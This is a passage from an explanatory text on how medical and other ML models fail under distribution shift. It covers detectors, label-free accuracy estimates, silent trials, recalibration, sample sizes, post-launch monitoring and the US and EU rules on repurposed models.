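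Another way to judge a detector aimed at errors is to count the mistakes it prevents and the correct answers it withholds. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 images. If it abstains on 200 of them and makes 40 mistakes on the other 800, it has avoided 60 mistakes and withheld 140 correct answers. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the answered images against the share of images answered, for every possible cut-off. A clinic could use the curve to choose its own balance between mistakes and unanswered images.

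However, drawing that curve for a new site requires labels from that site. *TrustLoRA* also reports that changed conditions make a network's mistakes much harder to tell from its correct answers, so the scores are least dependable when a model is repurposed, which is when they are most needed.

Neither kind of detector can catch concept shift when the inputs still look familiar, as with the Puerto Rican census records.

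### Counting the alarms

A detector with good benchmark results can still produce mostly false alarms when the inputs it looks for are rare, as a sepsis model does when few patients have sepsis. Suppose a clinic processes 1,000 images a day, 20 of which are unlike the training data. A detector that catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would raise about 19 correct alarms and 196 false ones a day.

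- True alarms: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False alarms: 0.20 × 980 = 196

Only 19 of the 215 alarms are correct, or about one in eleven, and one foreign image goes undetected. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, someone spends over seven hours a day checking them.

A stricter cut-off reduces the work but misses more foreign images. If the detector flags only 5% of familiar images, it raises 49 false alarms. But in Li and colleagues' tests, detectors based on class scores missed over 60% of foreign images at that cut-off. At the same rate, the clinic would catch fewer than 8 of its 20 foreign images.

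If a model moves somewhere very different and 500 of the 1,000 images are foreign, the original detector raises 475 true alarms and 100 false ones, so most alarms are now correct. The jump from 215 alarms a day to 575 is also a sign that the images have changed, and tests on whole batches of data build on this idea. But a person now has to read more than half the images, so the clinic has lost most of the benefit of the software.

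### Abstention in Thai eye clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, shows how abstaining can cause problems in practice. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system rejected many of the nurses' photographs as ungradable. It was checking image quality rather than novelty, but refusing to answer has much the same consequences in both cases.

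When the system rejects a photograph, the patient gets no result. The nurse can try again, which takes time, or refer the patient to a specialist, who may be far away. Before the clinics had the system, nurses assessed the photographs themselves and sent them to an ophthalmologist, who could use judgement on a poor image. A strict quality check may prevent some wrong answers, but it also rejects photographs that a person could have read. Beede and colleagues found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work, which a test on stored photographs would not have revealed.

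*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger study that Google and its Thai partners ran between December 2018 and March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. This independent check could reveal the system's failures, but it used the specialist time that screening software is supposed to save.

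The clinics referred 2,412 of these patients (31.5%). The figure combines patients with signs of disease, poor vision or ungradable images, so it does not show how much of the extra work came from abstention. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists among its unanswered questions whether the system is more objective than people in judging which images are ungradable.

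## Estimating a drop in accuracy without labels

A clinic can estimate how often a model is wrong there by labelling a sample of local cases, but labels can be slow or expensive to get. A detector that flags single strange inputs doesn't provide this estimate. Several methods are designed to provide it without local labels, using labelled data from the old setting and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new one.

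### Why inputs alone cannot settle it

Accuracy in a new setting, Q, depends on two things:

accuracy under Q = Σ Q(x) · Q(y = f(x) | x)

A model's accuracy depends on how often each input occurs and how likely the model's answer to that input is to be correct. Unlabelled data can reveal only the first. Suppose two clinics use the same yes-or-no model on exactly the same inputs. At one clinic, the model is right 90% of the time. At the other, the correct answer to every input is reversed, so the model is right 10% of the time. A method that uses only the inputs must give both clinics the same estimate, so it will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points at one of them.

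Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the old setting and of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting. Further assumptions must leave only one possible Q(y | x), the probability of each label given an input in the new setting. Anyone who knew Q(y | x) would also know the best answer to every input, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the ideal model for the new setting.

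Ordinary shifts are ambiguous too, not just extreme ones like a complete reversal. Suppose a model reports disease if and only if an X-ray shows a shadow. Among 1,000 patients at the old hospital, half of whom had the disease, the results were as follows.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 450 | 200 |
| No shadow | 50 | 300 |

The model was right about 750 patients, or 75%. At a new hospital, 450 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow, down from 650.

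- Under covariate shift, a shadow means the same as before, so 69% of patients with one have the disease and 86% of those without one are healthy. The model is right about 78% of patients.
- Under label shift, 90% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones still have a shadow. Only a disease rate of 10% would then produce 450 shadows, and the model is right about 63% of patients.

The same unlabelled X-rays fit both explanations, but accuracy has risen under one and fallen under the other. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right for both kinds of shift, so each method has to add its own assumption.

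| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Reweighting old cases for covariate shift | The same input has the same correct answer, and the old data include every kind of new input |
| Reweighting old cases for label shift | Each class looks the same as before |
| Average thresholded confidence | A confidence cut-off chosen in the old setting still gives the right count in the new one |
| Disagreement between models | Correct answers follow the same rule, and models that fit the old data diverge where the deployed model fails |
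| Accuracy on the line | Models that do better in the old setting also do better in the new one |

### Tests for a change in the inputs

Batch tests check whether the new inputs come from a different distribution, which is easier than estimating the drop in accuracy. A two-sample test measures the distance between a batch of old inputs and a batch of new ones. It then mixes the two batches, splits the mixture at random many times and measures the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones, the test flags a shift.

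A classifier test trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two groups come from the same distribution, that model can do no better than chance. Suppose it is tested on 100 held-out inputs, half from each group, and classifies 60 correctly. Random guessing would do that well only about 3% of the time, so the test detects a shift.

Other tests measure how often the deployed model predicts each class. In the X-ray example, the share of patients it classifies as diseased drops from 65% to 45%. A batch test would easily detect that drop, but the drop is equally compatible with accuracies of 78% and 63%.

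Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, found errors in both directions. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and applied it to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection built to match it closely. Accuracy fell by 13 percentage points. But with batches of 50 pictures and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, a two-sample test detected the shift in only 5% of batches, a classifier test in 4% and a test on predicted classes in 12%. Larger batches would give these tests more power, but would also let them detect smaller and less important changes.

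Shift detectors can also raise alarms when a model's performance has barely dropped. A model that used hospital records to predict deaths within 14 days kept nearly all its performance from 2018 to 2021, although patients and treatments changed, especially during the pandemic. But two of the shift detectors raised many alarms. In Lee's study of supply-chain models during COVID-19, the tests also detected a shift even in the task that had lost almost no coverage.

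In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that detecting drift is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. Their method estimates the performance of binary classifiers on tabular data. It assumes covariate shift, so users still have to judge whether that is the kind of change they face.

### Separating the population from the data pipeline

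Knowing what caused a shift can make that judgement easier. In their music-service example, Leest and colleagues simulated one shift caused by a real drop in listening and another caused by a faulty database join, and estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Reweighting, which assumes that the population changed, had an average error of 0.01 when subscribers actually listened less. When the join had failed, its error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. Optimal transport, which assumes that only the recording changed, pairs new records with old ones and uses the old records' labels. Its error was 0.05 for the failed join but 0.41 for the real change in listening. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

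The listening figures can't show which of the two causes is responsible, but the records of the pipeline (the software that collects and prepares the model's inputs) often can. Leest and colleagues propose saving extra information with each prediction, such as whether a join succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the code computed the inputs. An engineer can then test the model in four steps.

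1. Compare this information between the old and new periods. Suppose joins now fail for half of users and previously never did.
2. Copy the fault onto old, labelled records by replacing the affected columns with zeros in a random half of them.
3. Reweight the old records to match the new population, using only columns that the fault didn't touch or new records whose join succeeded.
4. Run the model on the altered records and score it against their known labels.

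Rerunning the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help. This is useful because a fault's size is a poor guide to its effect. Losing a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating another column may greatly reduce accuracy.

In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both current performance and the gain from a repair. The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified the fault. The reweighting also assumes that people who match on the untouched columns haven't changed in other ways, so it would miss concept shift.

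A model that moves to another organisation is a harder case, because the new pipeline may already differ from the original on the first day and keep different logs. Saving the source value next to the input computed from it, one of the proposed checks, could still help. If the same laboratory result produces different inputs at two hospitals, perhaps because only one converts the units, the difference comes from the pipeline and not the patients.

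### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method that uses only the model's confidence.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out labelled examples from the old setting.
2. Record its confidence in each of those examples.
3. Choose a threshold, t, so that the share of examples with confidence above t equals the accuracy.
4. In the new setting, use the share of unlabelled inputs with confidence above t as the estimate of accuracy.

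In symbols, with s(x) for the confidence and m new inputs,

estimated accuracy = (1/m) · Σ [s(x) > t]

The estimate is accurate as long as the number of answers above the threshold matches the number of correct answers, even if they are not the same answers. Using average confidence as the estimate is stricter, because it requires the confidences to be calibrated in the new setting.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text datasets, with shifts that included artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old datasets and new subgroups. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence that it works for many common shifts, but it doesn't show which new sites it will work for. Garg and colleagues say that the method must fail on some shifts.

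A shortcut can make the estimate fail badly. Suppose a two-class leaf app relies entirely on the earlier shortcut between dim light and late blight, which gave the right answer for 900 of 1,000 held-out pictures, an accuracy of 90%. The developer sets the threshold at 0.80 because 900 of the pictures have a confidence above it.

In a new district, half the leaves have blight and half the pictures are dim, as before, but the weather is unrelated to the disease. Light and disease therefore match in only 500 of 1,000 pictures. The app can still detect the light level easily, so its confidence is above 0.80 for 850 pictures. Its confidence is lower for the other 150 because they are slightly blurred.

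- Estimated accuracy: 850/1,000 = 85%
- True accuracy: 500/1,000 = 50%

The app does no better than chance, but the estimated drop in accuracy is mild. A test on predicted classes would also miss the failure, because the app still reports blight in half the pictures.

Reweighting the old data could give the correct estimate here. Mismatched pictures are five times as common in the new district as in the old data, so each of the 100 old mismatches gets a weight of 5 and each of the 900 matches gets a weight of 5/9. The weighted accuracy is 50%. But the app can't supply these weights, because that requires recognising both light and lesions, and it recognises only light.

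### Disagreement between models

Another approach applies the idea behind ensembles to whole batches. It compares the deployed model's predictions with those of other models that fit the old data about equally well, and treats unusually frequent disagreement as a sign that accuracy has fallen.

Nguyen and colleagues turned this idea into a monitoring method called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). It has three stages.

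1. Train: the developer trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average over these ranges gives the model's normal answer, ȳ.
2. Calibrate: D3M takes a batch of m familiar inputs, without their labels. For each input, it draws scores from the ranges, converts them to probabilities and draws a label, ŷ, at random from those probabilities. It then computes the share of the batch where the drawn label differs from the normal answer. After 5,000 such rounds it keeps the highest share:

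   φ = maxₖ (1/m) · Σᵢ [ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Repeating this for 1,000 familiar batches gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates. In deployment, D3M computes the same rate, φ, for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if φ reaches a chosen quantile of the familiar values. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, that quantile is the 90th percentile.

The cut-off for a heart-disease model was about 47%, so a new batch with a maximum disagreement rate of 55% would raise an alarm. The alarm does not estimate how far accuracy has fallen.

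In the heart-disease test, the training patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. Accuracy fell from 76% to about 65%. In the second test, Camelyon17, the model looks for cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Its accuracy was 94% and fell 5 points on images from a new hospital. The table gives the share of new batches that triggered an alarm. Because accuracy had fallen, every batch without an alarm is a missed case.

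| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% |

With 50 heart patients per batch, D3M caught 69% of the batches on average, and the rate varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 33 points). An ordinary classifier test caught 98% of the same batches. A small clinic might have to wait months to collect the 100 or 200 patients that D3M needs to be reliable.

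Nguyen and colleagues counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and kept training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply the same filter, since it requires only familiar data. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shift, and a hospital has no examples of that shift in advance. A 10% false-alarm rate also means about five false alarms a year if the hospital tests one batch a week.

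The larger hospital test used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and the same model for predicting death within 14 days that kept its performance through the pandemic. D3M raised few alarms over that period, unlike the two shift detectors. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the test data. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. The age test shows that D3M can raise alarms when performance falls. Its advantage over ordinary shift tests rests on the pandemic result, which comes from one dataset where the shift happened to be harmless.

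The method also has a mathematical guarantee, but only for an idealised version that compares the deployed model solely with alternatives that do well on the old data. The guarantee also assumes that correct answers follow the same rule in both settings. D3M's actual alternatives were weaker, and the ones that disagreed most scored 11 points lower on the training data than the heart-disease model did in validation. Even the idealised version fails, however large the batch, when the alternatives disagree as much on familiar inputs as on new ones.

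D3M probably shares the main weakness of confidence-based estimates. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the step that draws labels at random, the maximum disagreement rate was around 5% on both familiar and harmful batches, so D3M barely distinguished them. Most of its signal therefore seems to come from the random draws, which produce more disagreement when the model is less confident. The alternatives also use the same features and differ only in the last layer, so they can share a shortcut, as the members of an ensemble can. D3M might well raise no alarm about the leaf app in the new district.

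### Accuracy on the line

Some researchers have argued that old test scores are themselves a useful guide to the new setting. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many models on the same pairs of datasets and found that those with higher accuracy in the old setting usually had higher accuracy in the new one. The pattern, known as accuracy on the line, is roughly

Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(new accuracy), with a above zero

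Φ⁻¹ stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. If a is 2, a model with 98% accuracy in the old setting gets about 84% in the new one, and a model with 84% gets about 69%. Both lose a lot of accuracy, but the better model stays ahead.

The pattern can therefore help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. To predict accuracy in the new setting, the buyer would need the value of *a*, which requires labelled results from that setting or a similar one. Many researchers have also interpreted the pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a shortcut that raised accuracy in the old setting and lowered it in the new one would make the line slope downward.

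Teney and colleagues found such slopes when they compared a more varied set of models in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for reversals inside datasets where the overall line slopes upwards.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Model A scores better than model B at the old hospital, and both models now read 1,000 X-rays at a new one.

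| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 750 patients | 80% | 82% |
| Other 250 patients | 90% | 60% |
| All 1,000 patients | 82.5% | 76.5% |

Model A is the better choice on average and the worse choice for three-quarters of the patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. The OODSelect algorithm then searched for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which models with higher accuracy on the old data tended to have lower accuracy. The researchers counted a subset as reversed if the correlation between the two accuracies across models was below −0.3. These are the largest reversed subsets they found in four of the datasets.

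| New data | Examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 75% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 50% |
| Camera-trap pictures from another location | 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 3,929 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images and −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in the MIT EECS article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

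That claim is stronger than the experiment supports as a general finding. A correlation of −0.3 means that better models tended to do worse on the subset, but with many exceptions, so the top model didn't necessarily come last. The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets that a deliberate search could find, not the share of patients a typical model would fail.

The search was not simply fitting noise, however. The researchers chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on others. The X-ray reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups had different designs. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong, so the reversed subsets are not just the hardest cases. But the check used new models on the same images, so it doesn't show that the same kind of patient would be affected next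 month.

For that, the subsets would need recognisable features. The camera-trap subset had some, including infrared pictures and partly hidden animals, while the excluded pictures tended to show animals in daylight at the centre of the frame. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for less common conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall. The proportions by sex and race also differed. These clues are modest, and a hospital could not use them to pick out the patients at risk.

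One version of the paper by Salaudeen and colleagues says that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging over mixed data, but the abstract published by the conference says only that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the size of the reversed subset varied so much between datasets. Accuracy on the line is still a reasonable way to pick which model to try first, but another model could be better for a large group even when the chosen model's average accuracy is high.

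OODSelect needs labels to find such a group. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the pictures least like the training data, which requires no labels, but this consistently failed to find the reversals. A hospital that wants to know which patients a model serves badly therefore has to compare the model's answers with the patients' actual diagnoses.

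## Testing and monitoring with local outcomes

Comparing a model's answers with actual outcomes is the purpose of local validation. It has five steps.

1. State the new use: the patients, plants or prisoners the model will assess, the decision its output will inform, and the errors that would do most harm.
2. Collect representative cases with trustworthy labels. Consecutive patients are better than a selection with clear diagnoses, and the person who supplies the labels should not see the model's output.
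3. Run the model on new cases as they arrive, without showing staff its output. This is a silent trial.
4. Compare its performance across subgroups, such as age groups, wards and makes of scanner.
5. Accept the model, reset its threshold, recalibrate it, retrain it or reject it.

### A silent trial of a kidney model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which swollen kidneys in infants have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. In a silent trial on 150 new patients in 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

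The team first suspected that the model performed poorly because the patients were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the training images were JPEGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84 on the same patients.

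They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.92, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. They needed a second trial because they had used the first one to find the fix.

A small trial can detect a failure as complete as the first one. If the specificity had still been 69%, the chance of the model flagging all of five unobstructed kidneys, each from a different infant, would have been 0.31⁵, or about 1 in 350.

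Measuring sensitivity within subgroups requires more cases. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup that had obstructed kidneys, but the second trial had only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. If the true sensitivity for girls were 60%, the model would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. For infants with swelling on both sides, the reported sensitivity of 100% comes from a single scan.

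*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running such trials. Most studies reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians on site had found. A silent trial without that check can reveal crashes and missing data, but not wrong answers. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

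Silent trials can't measure whether a model helps patients, because nobody acts on its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends judging a model's benefit by patient outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial.

### Adjusting the model

If a model still ranks cases well but flags too few or too many, a new threshold may be enough to fix the problem. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model each needed a different threshold to catch the same share of cases.

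If the ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong, the developer can recalibrate the model. A common method replaces each probability, p, with a new one, p′:

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b · ln[p / (1 − p)]

The developer estimates the intercept a and slope b from local outcomes. Changing only a multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose patients with a stated risk of 20% turn out to have the illness 10% of the time. Their odds should be 1/9 instead of 1/4, so the factor is 4/9, and a stated risk of 50% becomes 31%. A slope below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot correct a model that ranks them badly.

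If the model ranks cases poorly, the kidney team's experience suggests that the hospital should check the data pipeline before concluding that the model is at fault. If the pipeline is sound, the hospital must either retrain the model on local cases or reject it. Any adjusted model needs another test on new cases.

### How many local cases a test needs

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the number of cases a test needs. A hospital that expects its sepsis model to catch about 60% of cases could use them to work out how many cases it needs to measure that figure to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

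- Sepsis cases needed: 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² ≈ 93
- Patients needed, if 2.2% have sepsis: 93 / 0.022 ≈ 4,200

Wong and colleagues found the 2.2% rate at MetroHealth in Cleveland, before exclusions. MetroHealth sees 4,200 patients in about 16 days, but a clinic that sees 20 a day would need seven months. Whittle and colleagues suggest a stricter margin of 5 points, which requires four times as many patients. The clinic would then need more than two years, and the model or the patients may have changed by that time.

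Measuring calibration can take even more cases. In Whittle and colleagues' example, a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, 42 patients were enough to estimate sensitivity at a low threshold, but estimating the calibration slope (the best-fitting b in the formula above) required 949. An older rule of thumb, which *External validation of clinical prediction models* attributes to Steyerberg, is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advises calculating the number for each model and setting instead, and warns that many external validation studies are too small.

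A small clinic with 20 sepsis cases can estimate sensitivity to within about 21 points either way, which is enough to detect a severe drop but not to choose a threshold. PPV is quicker to measure. If it is about 20%, the clinic needs 62 flagged patients for a 10-point margin, which would take about 940 patients and seven weeks. But PPV accounts only for false alarms, so it doesn't show how many cases the model misses. Several clinics could pool their cases, although a pooled figure can hide large differences between them.

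Testing is harder for rare crop diseases. If one plant in 1,000 has a disease, a random sample would need about 93,000 plants to include 93 diseased ones. An agency would do better to search for diseased plants, since 93 are enough to estimate sensitivity however rare the disease is. Those plants have to include mild cases, which are easy to overlook and which the early cassava model mostly missed in its field test. To calculate PPV, the agency would also need to test healthy plants and estimate how common the disease is. If a disease has not yet reached the district, there are no local cases for testing whether the app would recognise it.

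### Different patients or a faulty model

A model may do worse in a new hospital than in its developer's tests because the patients are different or because the model is faulty. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that researchers often confuse these two causes. They studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had an aortic valve replaced through a catheter. They used data from four hospitals to build a model that predicts death within 30 days, then tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each hospital as the test site.

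The model did worse at four of the five test hospitals than in internal validation. When the researchers reweighted each hospital's patients to resemble those in the training data, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four and persisted at the other. Most of the gap at those three therefore seems to come from differences between their patients and those in the training data.

That is reassuring for the hospitals that supplied the training data, but less so for a new hospital, which can't choose its patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues split the patients at each of five hospitals by their similarity to the training data and found markedly higher error among the dissimilar patients at every hospital. At two hospitals, these patients were a small group, and the researchers suggest using the model there but withholding its predictions for them. At the other three, the group was large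 enough that they recommend adapting the model.

A hospital deciding whether to use a model unchanged should therefore judge it by its results on all local patients, whatever the cause of the gap. Knowing the cause helps the hospital choose a remedy. If unfamiliar patients account for the gap, the hospital can exclude them or add similar patients to the training data. If the gap persists after matching, the model may have fitted chance patterns in its training data, or the same patient may have a different risk at the new hospital (concept shift).

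The evidence has two weaknesses. The study's main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). This score rises with the death rate even when the predicted risks are correct. If everyone in a group has a 3% risk and the model predicts 3%, the score is about 0.03, but with a correctly predicted risk of 10% it is 0.09. The dissimilar patients may have had higher errors partly because more of them died. The hospitals also recorded their data in one national registry with shared definitions, so their records probably differed less than hospital records usually do. Differences between patients may explain less of the performance gap where hospitals record data differently.

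Azizmalayeri and colleagues' measure of similarity could still help a hospital that is buying a model. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then reconstructs it, on the original data. It reconstructs records badly when patients are unlike those in the original data. A developer could share this network without sharing patient records. Before collecting outcomes, the hospital could use it to estimate how many of its patients are unfamiliar in this way.

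### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes a local test can fail later. *What is Validation?*, a guide from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, advises agencies to re-evaluate and recalibrate risk tools as their populations and practices change.

How soon an organization can check a model against local outcomes depends on how long those outcomes take. A hospital knows about 30-day deaths after a month, while a parole board may wait years to learn who reoffended. Alarms that don't need outcome data can prompt an earlier check, but the organization still needs outcomes to confirm the problem.

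If labels are expensive, an expert can review a regular audit sample. The sample has to include records the model did not flag, and even then it gives only a rough estimate of how many cases the model misses. For example, if 2.2% of 4,200 patients have sepsis, a model with 60% sensitivity catches about 55 cases and misses 37. If its PPV is 20%, it leaves about 3,900 patients unflagged. A random sample of 400 of them should contain about four missed cases, but it could easily contain two or six. The hospital would estimate the sensitivity at 73% if it found two and 48% if it found six.

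Control charts help staff distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 alerts a month and normally finds 20 correct. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the average:

0.20 ± 3 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.08 to 0.32

If PPV falls to 10%, a typical month would still be inside the limits, and the chart would take about five months on average to raise an alarm.

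Sequential tests accumulate evidence from one alert to the next, so they can react sooner. To detect a fall in PPV from 20% to 10%, the hospital keeps a running total:

- for each false alert, add ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.118
- for each correct alert, subtract ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693
- if the total falls below zero, reset it to zero
- if it reaches 5, raise an alarm

If PPV falls to 10%, this total reaches 5 after about 120 alerts on average, or a little over a month. If nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm about once in four years, more often than the chart would. Neither method shows why PPV has fallen. It can also fall because sepsis has become rarer, in which case the model may need no repair.

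When staff act on predictions, they change the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents it in 40. The records then show 60 cases among 200 alerts, so the measured PPV falls from 50% to 30% because the alerts worked. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk.

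The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The kidney model's outcome was whether the infant had surgery. If surgeons saw its predictions and operated on more of the infants it flagged, more of its predictions would count as correct. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics. The alerts were live during their study and could have prompted some of those orders. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that the overall effect was small, although opposite effects could have cancelled out.

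*TRIAGE* points out that silent trials avoid this problem because the predictions do not influence care. Their results give the hospital a clean baseline. After launch, the hospital can record which alerts staff acted on. Hiding the output for a few randomly chosen patients would give a cleaner measurement, but that is hard to justify if the alerts protect people.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many recommendations on monitoring but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

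### How often hospitals check

About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Of those, 61% said in surveys that they evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they evaluated them for bias.

The 2024 figures look much better. The federal report *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after launch. But those figures include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. The share that had checked all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias.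 The table gives the 2024 shares by this stricter measure.

| Hospitals using predictive models | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Users of the leading records supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Users of other suppliers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

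Independent hospitals are furthest behind, with 44% checking accuracy in 2023 and 41% in 2024. The hospitals that most need to test their models are often the least able to do so. Paige Nong, who led the 2023 study, told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients.

Even the higher figures may overstate local testing. The survey asked about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its parent system had tested the model in a city. About half of hospitals responded, and 15% of those using predictive models did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy.

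### Who has to test when the use changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device for the intended use on its label. A company that wants to sell adult X-ray software for use on children generally needs a new clearance, supported by evidence for that use. However, doctors may use a legally marketed device for purposes not on its label (off-label use). If a hospital decides on its own to run the adult software on children, device law generally doesn't require anyone to test it on them first. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, but the request doesn't require anyone to measure it.

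*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that even for a silent trial, a US ethics board must first decide whether the system counts as a medical device and so needs extra oversight.

The European Union's AI Act bases a provider's duties on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use and conditions the provider specifies. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, and organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions and watch how the systems perform. A user who repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

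Most of the EU AI Act's rules have applied since August 2026, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, says the amendment mostly bought time. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

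Neither system of law closely matches the technical risk. A hospital that uses a model exactly as labelled may still have different scanners, patients and recording habits from those in the training data, but the rule on repurposing does not apply because the intended purpose has not changed. The EU AI Act does not list crop diagnosis as a high-risk use, so it does not require a leaf app's developer to test the app in each new region. Canada's prison law, as the Supreme Court read it in *Ewert*, goes further by placing a duty of accuracy on the organisation that uses the score.

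## How far general-purpose models share these failures

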